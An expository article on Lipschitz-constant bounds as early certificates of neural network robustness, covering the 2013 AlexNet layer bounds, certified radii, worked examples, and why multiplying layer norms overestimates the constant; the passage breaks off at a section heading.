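# Lipschitz-constant bounds as the earliest certificates of neural network robustness

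## What a Lipschitz constant says about a classifier

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. For a neural network that classifies images, such a limit makes it possible to prove that no small alteration of a given image can change the network's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate of robustness. The idea and the problem it addresses entered the field together in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They showed that a change too slight for a person to notice could make a good image classifier give a wrong answer, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They also bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. *Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the underlying inequality to an 1864 study of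 Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz.

### Scores and distances

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers as input and outputs a list of scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the input has 784 entries, which give the brightness of each pixel in a 28 by 28 image on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector (the bias) and applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), to every entry. Many networks finish with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the analysis can stop just before it.

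The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the next-highest class score. To change the prediction, a perturbation must reduce the predicted class's lead over some other class by at least the margin.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its length. Suppose someone brightens all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1. The perturbation has size 0.1 in the maximum norm, which is the largest single change. Its size is 2.8 in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and 78.4 in the sum norm, which adds up the absolute changes. A robustness radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is specified, since a radius of 0.3 in the maximum norm allows far heavier alteration than the same radius in the Euclidean norm.

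The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the size, in a chosen norm, of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. It is usually very hard to compute for a deep network, so most methods in this field bound it from above or below.

### The constant and the gradient

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Move the input by a distance r, and the output moves by at most L times r. If only inputs within a stated ball around one point count, the same quantity is the local Lipschitz constant, and whatever follows from it holds only inside that ball. Strictly speaking, the constant belongs to the scores and not to the predicted label. As Brau and colleagues point out, the label jumps abruptly at a boundary between classes, so no classifier that uses more than one label can have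 a Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

For a single score that varies smoothly, L is the steepest slope anywhere, which is the maximum length of the gradient. That length must be measured in the dual of the norm used for the input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the rule as 1/p + 1/q = 1, where p labels the norm for the input and q the norm for the gradient. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is its own dual, while the maximum norm and the sum norm are duals of each other.

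Suppose, for example, that the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and the perturbation has size 1. Under the maximum norm, both inputs can rise by 1 at once, so the function can rise by 3 + 4 = 7, the gradient's sum norm. Under the sum norm, the function rises most when the whole perturbation goes to the second input, and the rise is 4, the gradient's maximum norm. Under the Euclidean norm, the function rises most along the gradient, by 5, the gradient's Euclidean norm. ReLU has no gradient at its kink at zero, but Weng and colleagues showed that the argument still holds if one-sided slopes replace the gradient.

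The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies by a matrix is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Adding a bias doesn't change the constant, because it shifts both outputs equally. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. When one layer feeds the next, their combined constant is at most the product of their individual constants. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L for a whole network of such layers. This upper bound is called the product bound, and it takes the least computation of any available bound.

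### From the constant to a radius

Take an input x that the network assigns to class c, and pick any rival class. Let g(x) be the lead of c over that rival, one score minus the other. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, introduced the name cross-Lipschitz constant for the Lipschitz constant of such a difference; call it K. By definition the lead cannot fall faster than K per unit of distance, so for any perturbation δ

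g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − K · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x)/K, so within that distance the rival class cannot score higher than the predicted class. The smallest such ratio over all rivals is a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion at x. Weng and colleagues draw the argument as a double cone with its tip at g(x) and sides of slope ±K. The function has to stay inside the cone, and the radius is the distance at which the cone's lower edge reaches zero.

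With two classes, the certified radius is the margin divided by K. With more classes, the class with the second-highest score does not always determine the radius. If c leads one class by 2 with K = 1 and another by 3 with K = 3, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the certified radius is 1.

Often the only constant to hand is L for the whole vector of scores. The certificate then needs a correction. If the input moves by r, the score vector moves by at most L · r in Euclidean length, and the most damaging way to use that movement is to lower the winner and raise the rival by equal amounts, L · r/√2 each. The gap closes by √2 · L · r, which gives

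certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this version in full. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the factor for other norms. The factor is 1 when the sum norm measures both inputs and scores, and 2 for the maximum norm, because the winning score can fall by L · r while the rival score rises by L · r.

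Tsuzuku and colleagues also describe a slightly tighter bound for networks whose last layer is a plain matrix. They multiply a bound on the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final matrix. That length is never more than √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, so when the product bound is used, this method never gives a looser result.

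The formula is still in use. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies networks of one to two billion parameters by dividing the predicted class's lead by an upper bound on that lead's Lipschitz constant. The methods for obtaining the bound have changed over the years.

### A linear classifier, worked through

Let there be two inputs and two classes, with scores

first class: 2x₁ + x₂
second class: −x₁ − 3x₂.

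At the point (2, 1) the scores are 5 and −5, so the classifier predicts the first class with a margin of 10. For an input (x₁, x₂), the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is therefore K = 5, and the certified radius at (2, 1) is 10/5 = 2.

The true distance to the boundary is also 2. Moving two units straight against the gradient leads to (0.8, −0.6), where both scores equal 1. The radius is 10/7, about 1.43, in the maximum norm and 10/4 = 2.5 in the sum norm, and in each case a perturbation of exactly that size produces a tie. Hein and Andriushchenko note that the bound is exact for every linear classifier. The slope is the same everywhere, so the lead can shrink at the fastest rate K permits all the way to the boundary. In a deep network the slope varies, and a certificate built on the global constant has to assume the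 steepest slope along the whole path.

For the same point, the √2 formula gives a radius of 10/(√2 × 3.62), or about 1.95, where 3.62 is the approximate spectral norm of the weight matrix. This is slightly less than 2 and still correct. A method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and a sound bound is loose if it is far from the true value. The bound of 1.95 is not loose, but 100 is also a valid upper bound on K, and it gives a radius of 0.1, which is correct but too small to be of much use.

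A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin from 10 to 100 and the Lipschitz constant K from 5 to 50, but the decision boundary does not move.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Suppose an attacker who has never seen the formula lowers the second input and finds that the scores at (2, −2) are 2 and 4. The prediction has flipped at a distance of 3, which proves that the minimum adversarial distortion at (2, 1) is at most 3. A better attack could lower this bound towards 2. Attacks give upper bounds because a successful one shows that a change of that size is enough, but not whether a smaller change would also be enough. A certificate gives a lower bound, so the attack and the √2 certificate together place the true value between 1.95 and 3.

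An estimate of the Lipschitz constant guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. It may be closer to the true value than both bounds, but without more information we can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Goodfellow (2018) wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, which criticises a robustness score computed from sampled gradients.

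The same care applies to L, but in the opposite direction, because L is in the denominator. Overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, while underestimating it makes the radius too large. In the linear example, setting K to 2.5 would give a "certified" radius of 4, which would wrongly include the attacker's point at distance 3. A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the constant. The largest gradient measured across many sample points is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, since the gradient may be larger between them.

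*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a bug in a published program by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz constants to certify networks. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no protection against adversarial examples, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel, leaving the true constants essentially unchanged, but the bug made the program compute very small ones. The program rated 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

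Fixing the bug would not have made the method sound, because the program computed spectral norms by power iteration. Power iteration starts from a random vector, repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose, and reports how much the matrix stretches the result. The spectral norm is the greatest stretch over all vectors, so this estimate can equal the norm or fall below it, but a certificate needs a value that is never too low. Tobler and colleagues switched to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. On a digit network trained for robustness, they certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, against 95.76% with the unsound program, so power iteration can evidently come very close to the norm.

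A failed certificate is weak evidence that a classifier is vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013 that small Lipschitz bounds guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist. A network may be hard to fool and still have no useful certificate because the available bound on its Lipschitz constant is too loose.

### Stable is not the same as correct

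The derivation doesn't use the correct label, so a certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. If the network classifies a 7 as a 1, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every input in the ball as a 1. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, which makes it perfectly stable but gives it no predictive value. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a stated radius.

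Certified accuracy assumes that the right answer stays the same across the ball, which may not be true at large radii. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4 in the maximum norm. They altered digits within that radius until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to turn some digits into others, and the certified prediction is then wrong for the altered image.

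## The 2013 bound on AlexNet, layer by layer

### The search for adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the perturbation r of smallest Euclidean length that makes the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They approximated this r by minimising a weighted sum of its length and the network's loss for the wrong label, a penalty that falls as the network comes to favour that label. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that follows gradients and estimates the function's curvature.

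"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the search for adversarial examples succeeded on every image tried. The networks tested were small digit classifiers, a classifier built on top of a very large network trained on YouTube images, and AlexNet. For AlexNet, the paper shows photographs that the network labels "ostrich" after changes too faint to see, and gives an average distortion of 0.006508 over 64 examples.

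Random testing would have missed the adversarial examples. On a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while larger Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues turned next to an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which covers every direction, including the rare ones that random noise almost never hits.

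### One norm per layer

AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of a 2012 paper) describes a network of 60 million parameters with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Szegedy and colleagues treated it as a chain of these eight layers, so the product bound is L₁ · L₂ · … · L₈, with one constant for each layer.

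The bias and ReLU cannot increase distances, so the norm of the weights alone bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected layer, this bound is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. ReLU often reduces distances. For example, it maps 3 and −2, which are 5 apart, to 3 and 0, which are 3 apart.

A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds to each patch, is also a matrix. AlexNet's first layer turns 150,528 input values into 290,400 outputs, so its full matrix would have about 44 billion entries, nearly all of them zero or copies of one another. Szegedy and colleagues avoided writing out this matrix by working with frequencies.

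A one-dimensional filter that adds each value to its neighbour turns the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 into 2, 2, 2, 2 and the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. A convolution can change the height and position of a wave but not its frequency. The Fourier transform rewrites any signal as a sum of such waves, and by Parseval's formula it preserves Euclidean length up to a fixed factor. The filter's norm is therefore the largest factor by which it stretches any single frequency, which is 2 in this example.

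With C input channels and D output channels, each frequency ξ has a small matrix A(ξ) of D rows in place of a single stretching factor, and

‖W‖ = the largest value of ‖A(ξ)‖ over all frequencies ξ.

The stride complicates this because AlexNet's first layer moves its filters four pixels at a time, and sampling that coarsely makes some waves of different frequencies look the same. In two dimensions, 16 frequencies merge into one. Szegedy and colleagues put the merging frequencies side by side in A(ξ), which has C · Δ² columns for C input channels and a stride of Δ. The first layer has three colour channels and 96 filters, so it needs matrices of only 96 by 48.

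They published these bounds. The last column isn't in their paper and multiplies the bounds from the top down.

| Layer | Size | Stride | Upper bound | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96 | 4 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 1 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
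| Convolution 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 1 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9216 × 4096 | – | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4096 × 4096 | – | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4096 × 1000 | – | 4 | 792,792 |

For a convolution, the size column gives the input channels, the height and width of a filter, and the number of filters. The sizes differ slightly from those of the original AlexNet, because Krizhevsky and colleagues split their network across two graphics processors, so a filter in the second layer receives only 48 of the 96 channels. Either Szegedy and colleagues analysed an unsplit version or they ignored the split when they wrote down the sizes, but the method works with or without the split.

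### The certificate for one image

Szegedy and colleagues did not multiply the bounds together, and they did not divide a margin by the result. Both steps are simple arithmetic. The product is about 793,000. Suppose AlexNet classifies a photograph with a margin of 10, which is a confident prediction: after the softmax, the winning class has about 22,000 times the probability of its closest rival. The formula for a bound on the whole score vector gives

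10 / (√2 × 793,000) ≈ 0.000009

as the Euclidean radius within which the prediction cannot change.

That radius is smaller than any change an ordinary image file can record, so the certified ball around a stored photograph contains no other photograph that could be stored in the same format. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Changing one colour value of one pixel by a single step perturbs the image by about 0.0039, more than 400 times the radius.

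The attack gives a second yardstick. For digits, Szegedy and colleagues define distortion as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. If the AlexNet figure of 0.006508 follows the same definition, multiplying it by the square root of the number of input values turns it into a Euclidean length. AlexNet takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, and

0.006508 × √150,528 ≈ 2.5.

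Under the product bound, an image with a margin of 10 has a certified radius of 0.000009. Going by the average, it has an adversarial example at a distance of about 2.5. Its minimum adversarial distortion lies between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of roughly 280,000. To be certified out to 2.5, an image would need a margin of about 2.8 million.

These figures assume that the first layer receives pixel values between 0 and 1, the range Szegedy and colleagues used for their attack. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on raw colour values from 0 to 255, after subtracting the average image. If the bound of 2.75 refers to a first layer that takes raw values, the same perturbation is 255 times longer at that layer, and the required margin rises to about 720 million. The number of inputs matters much less, since the 227 × 227 pixels used in some versions of AlexNet raise the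 distortion only from 2.52 to 2.56.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation on another trained copy of AlexNet, with pixel values from 0 to 255. They obtained 0.26, 6.8, 6.5, 13.4 and 16.1 for the five convolutional layers. The last four are similar in size to the 2013 figures, but the first is about a tenth of the 2013 value. Differences in input scale and training may each explain some of that gap. The product of the five values is about 2,510, compared with 15,881 in 2013.

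The norm of the first layer alone is weak evidence of where instability starts, because it depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Dividing every pixel value by 255 and multiplying the first layer's weights by 255 makes the norm 255 times larger but leaves the classifier unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues concluded from the first entry that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer, and a bound above 1 allows a layer to amplify a perturbation. But in the copy that Zou and colleagues studied, the bound is well below 1, so by the same reasoning the first layer there could only shrink perturbations.

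### Pooling, normalisation and the stride

Even a tiny radius can be proven safe if 793,000 is an upper bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant. The table includes only eight layers, but Krizhevsky and colleagues also placed max-pooling and response normalisation layers between them.

Max-pooling shrinks a grid of values by sliding a window over it and keeping the largest value in each window. Szegedy and colleagues argued that max-pooling never expands distances, because each output is a copy of one of the inputs. This is true if each input belongs to only one window. If windows overlap, the same input can be the largest value in several of them, and a change to it appears in the output several times.

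Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, illustrate this with the row 1, 1, 4, 2, 3, 2, 1. Taking the maximum over windows of three values that move two steps at a time gives the outputs 4, 4, 3. Raising the 4 to 5 changes the outputs to 5, 5, 3, so the input moves by 1 and the output by √2. On a two-dimensional grid, one value can lie in four such windows, so changing it by 1 can move four outputs by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of √4 = 2.

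Avant and Morgansen prove that the Lipschitz constant of max-pooling is the square root of the largest number of windows that share an input, and remark that the literature sometimes overlooks this. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) contains a similar result for other norms. If each input belongs to at most m windows, the factor is m^(1/p) for the p-norm. When m is 4, the factor is 4 for the sum norm (p = 1), 2 for the Euclidean norm (p = 2) and 1 for the maximum norm (p = ∞).

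Krizhevsky and colleagues used overlapping pooling windows throughout AlexNet, three values wide and spaced two apart, because this lowered the error rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with separate windows of width two. AlexNet has three of these pooling layers, one after each of the two normalisation layers and one after the fifth convolution. Each can contribute a factor of up to 2, so the product needs to be up to 8 times larger, or about 6.3 million. For a margin of 10, the radius falls from 0.000009 to about 0.000001. AlexNet's true constant may still be below 793,000, but the argument doesn't prove it, and a certificate needs that proof. Zou and colleagues' product for the convolutional part of their network also has no factor for pooling.

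Response normalisation probably lowers the bound. It divides each unit's output by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours. Szegedy and colleagues analysed a layer that maps x to x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ and showed that its Lipschitz constant is at most ε^(−γ) for γ between 0.5 and 1, but they gave no value for it in their table. AlexNet uses ε = 2 and γ = 0.75, which would give a factor of about 0.59 for each of the two normalisation layers. If both factors apply, the corrected product falls from 6.3 million to about 2.2 million. However, the formula does not fit AlexNet exactly, because it divides the whole layer by one total, whereas AlexNet divides each unit by a total over a few neighbouring channels. A rigorous bound would need a separate argument for that case.

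The formula as printed also has a problem with the stride. Take a layer that does no filtering and only keeps every fourth pixel in each direction. An image that is black everywhere except at the kept pixels passes through with its length unchanged, so the norm of this layer is 1. In the printed formula, A(ξ) is a row of 16 entries, each equal to 1/16. The length of that row is 1/4, a quarter of the correct value. The printed definition of the Fourier transform also has N² in its exponent where N is standard, so both may be slips in the text that never affected the computation. But if Szegedy and colleagues used the printed formula to compute their bound of 2.75 for the first layer, the correct value is 11. The other convolutional layers have a stride of 1, so the stride problem doesn't affect their bounds.

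A radius of 0.000009 was already too small to use, so these corrections make no practical difference. But they mean the eight published bounds do not amount to a proven bound for AlexNet as Krizhevsky and colleagues built it, although the method is sound for a network made only of the layers it covers.

### What Szegedy and colleagues concluded

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes the layer norms as a conservative measure of the network's instability, consistent with the adversarial examples it reports but not proof that such examples exist. It also says that the bounds don't explain why one altered image often fools several separately trained networks.

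The large bounds of 2013 allow a small change in the input to cause a large change in the output, but they do not show that this happens. A network with a far smaller true constant could have the same product of 793,000, because multiplying the norms assumes that each layer stretches a perturbation most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer delivers it. Brau and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write, more recently, that the bounds explain why two almost identical images can receive very different scores. The evidence that AlexNet is fragile comes from the attacks, and the bounds only fail to rule fragility out.

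The 2013 statement that small bounds rule out adversarial examples is incomplete without a margin and a distance. A network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.01 has a certified radius of about 0.007, and it may well have adversarial examples just outside that radius.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which they thought might help the network generalise. They reported no experiment with such a penalty, but later researchers built certified networks by controlling the same norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of the layer bounds as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks in practice, but notes that it can be far too conservative. Avant and Morgansen computed it for one image on their own seven-layer digit network, which had 99% test accuracy. They obtained a certified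 radius of 0.0005, which is much larger than nine millionths but still less than a single step of brightness in one pixel.

### The first certificate

In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko wrote that they were showing formal guarantees on the robustness of a classifier "for the first time". Whether that is right depends on what counts as a guarantee. The 2013 paper gives the inequality and the layer norms, but it gives no margin or radius and does not certify any image. The last step would have taken only a line of arithmetic, though the result would have been of little use.

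Well before 2013, engineers had used Lipschitz constants to prove properties of trained networks for aircraft. The European patent *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), which goes back to an American application of December 1999, describes how to verify a network for safety-critical software such as fuel gauging. The network replaces a large look-up table, and the proof must show that the network's output always stays close enough to the table's. The American version, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, starts by setting upper and lower limits for every input, so the proof only has to cover a bounded region.

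*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) shows how to bound the error between a network and the table it approximates. The error is measured at a set of test points, then bounded everywhere between them using the maximum rates at which the network and the table can change. If the error at a test point is e, and the two functions change by at most K₁ and K₂ per unit of distance, the error at distance d from that point is at most e + (K₁ + K₂) · d. A robustness certificate uses the same reasoning, with the margin in place of the permitted error. These proofs covered numerical outputs of small networks with few inputs, and did not address whether an image keeps its class when it is changed slightly.

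A different line of work used automated reasoning. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced a network with a simplified model of linear constraints, built so that if the model is safe, the network is safe too. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls this the seminal contribution to the field, although the aircraft patent is about a decade older. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, applied automated verification to image classifiers and adversarial perturbations some months before Hein and Andriushchenko's paper.

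The 2017 claim is too strong if read broadly. In their introduction, Hein and Andriushchenko state it more narrowly, as the first "instance-specific" guarantees, meaning a certified radius for a given input. The 2013 paper doesn't contradict this narrower claim, because its bounds are global and it never applied them to an input. The work of Huang and colleagues comes closer to being a counterexample, because it also concerns decisions about individual images. It differs in being what Brau and colleagues call verification rather than certification. A verifier tries to prove that the prediction holds within a radius chosen in advance, whereas a certificate supplies the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko's formula supplies the radius, and it uses the steepest slope near the image instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

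## Why multiplying layer norms overshoots

AlexNet's product bound of 793,000 multiplies the worst cases of eight layers, although there may be no single perturbation that produces all of them. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite published cases in which the product bound was too large by factors of about 100 to more than 10²⁰. Several effects combine to make the bound this loose, and each can be isolated in a very small network.

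### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Their matrices, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), each have a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But together the layers leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound overshoots because the second layer shrinks the input that the first layer stretches most. Placing a ReLU between the layers doesn't change the bound or the true constant.

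Kuang and colleagues prove that for networks that have no activation functions and compute the identity, the product bound is exact only if every layer stretches all directions equally. If one layer stretches some directions more than others, the other layers have to undo the difference, but the product bound misses this correction because each norm measures only a layer's largest stretch.

In this example, the slack depends entirely on how the weights are scaled between layers. For any positive number a, ReLU(ax) equals a · ReLU(x), so dividing the weights leading into a unit by 10 and multiplying the weights leading out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. Doing this to the first unit and the reverse to the second turns both layers into the identity matrix and lowers the product bound from 100 to 1. Rescaling in the wrong direction can make the product bound of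 a ReLU network arbitrarily large.

Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer network trained to recognise digits. Rescaling lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method, a kind of optimisation that takes much more computation, lowered it to 17.88 in just under five minutes. Rescaling alone therefore achieved slightly more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement.

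### Units that are never on together

Two ReLU units are enough to build the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Consider a ReLU network that computes |x|, whose first layer is a column with entries 1 and −1 and whose second layer is a row with entries 1 and 1. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2, but the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. Moving x by 1 moves the inputs of the two hidden units by a Euclidean distance of √2. Because x and −x are never both positive, one of the units is always off, and the change in its input doesn't reach the output.

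The absolute value of |x| is |x| again, so a network can repeat this block n times without changing its output. The true Lipschitz constant stays at 1, but the product bound rises to 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten copies and more than a million for twenty.

Rescaling can't fix this. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove that no ReLU network computes |x| with a product bound below 2 when each layer is measured in the maximum norm. They add the total change in a function's slope along a line to the size of its slope at each end, which gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. This sum is at most 2k for a network with product bound k, so k must be at least 2. For a function that oscillates forever, such as the sine, no finite k is enough, even though its slope never exceeds 1.

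Huster and colleagues also say their limit extends to the Euclidean norm, but their argument relies on the false claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its norm under the maximum norm. A column of two ones, for example, has a spectral norm of √2 but a norm of 1 under the maximum norm. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a weaker Euclidean result, that a ReLU network whose layers all have spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent |x|.

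The product bound also overshoots in trained networks. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) trained 20 small ReLU networks on samples of |x| and computed their Lipschitz constants exactly. The constants averaged 1.15, while the product bounds averaged 3.12.

Biases can decide which units are ever on together, and the product bound ignores them. Consider

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

The first unit is on only above 1 and the second only below −1. The function is flat between those points and has slope 1 outside them, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If both biases are changed from −1 to 1, both units are on between −1 and 1, where the function equals 2x, so the constant is 2. The two networks have the same weights and therefore the same product bound, 2, which is exact for the second network but twice the true constant for the first. Any valid bound computed from the weights alone must hold for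 both networks, so it cannot be lower than 2.

The overestimate can be much larger. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, one unit computes ReLU(1000x), and the next multiplies the result by −1000 and applies ReLU again. The input to the second ReLU is never positive, so the output is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 1,000,000.

### Steep places far from the data

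Even an exact global constant can be a poor guide to what happens near an image. Suppose a classifier looks at one pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1, and the lead of one class over the other is

ReLU(x) + 99 · ReLU(x − 5).

In a one-pixel example, the classifier's lead (the top class's score minus the runner-up's) has slope 1 when the brightness x is between 0 and 5, and slope 100 above 5. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore 100. At x = 0.5 the lead is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/100 = 0.005. But brightness can't exceed 1, and over the permitted range the slope is only 1. The lead doesn't reach zero until x = 0, a distance of 0.5, which is a hundred times the certified radius.

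How much this matters in practice varies. For a small network that predicts wine quality, Splittgerber found an exact constant of 4.23 over all inputs. It fell to 4.12 when every input had to lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and to 3.32 between −0.1 and 0.1. On AlexNet and the deeper image classifier VGG-16, Avant and Morgansen's upper bounds for small balls around an image were far below their global bounds, but the two converged as the balls grew. Part of this reduction comes from a better analysis of which units can be on, not from staying close to the data.

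*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound with the slopes measured at and near the data. The largest of these slopes is a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant. If it is far below the product bound, the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

### Computing the constant exactly

A ReLU network is linear wherever its activation pattern (which units are on) stays the same. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the linear maps for patterns that at least one input produces. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that finding this maximum in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard even for two layers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in polynomial time.

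The proof uses a simple network with as many hidden ReLU units as inputs, no biases, and an output that sums the units. The gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the vectors.

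With the vectors (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the candidates for the Lipschitz constant are 2 for the first alone, 1.41 for the second alone and 1.41 for both together. The constant is the largest of these, 2, while the product bound is 3.24. The number of subsets doubles with each added unit, from four for two units to about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Scaman and Virmaux showed that finding the subset with the largest value is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

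Later results rule out some obvious ways around this. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness from the Euclidean norm to every p-norm. For networks with three layers, even approximation within a fixed factor is NP-hard. Restricting the network to a single input doesn't help either. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) turns a logical formula into a one-input network whose steepest slope is proportional to the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. Approximating that slope within a factor of 22/21, an error of less than 5%, is NP-hard.

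Some stronger hardness claims depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, ruled out efficient approximation even within factors that grow almost as fast as the network's size, and Froese and colleagues argued that listing all the linear regions is essentially the best possible method. OpenAI's AI later refuted the hypothesis, in October 2026, as The New York Times (2026) reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science". The refutation included a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow (October 2026) in "The Exponential Time Refutation". It doesn't affect the NP-hardness results, which assume only P ≠ NP.

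NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the exact Lipschitz constant of a small network can often be computed. Splittgerber did this for a bicycle-rental network with 44 hidden units in about 11 hours. The exact constant was 10,802, while multiplying the layer norms gave a bound of 30,848.

### AutoLip and SeqLip

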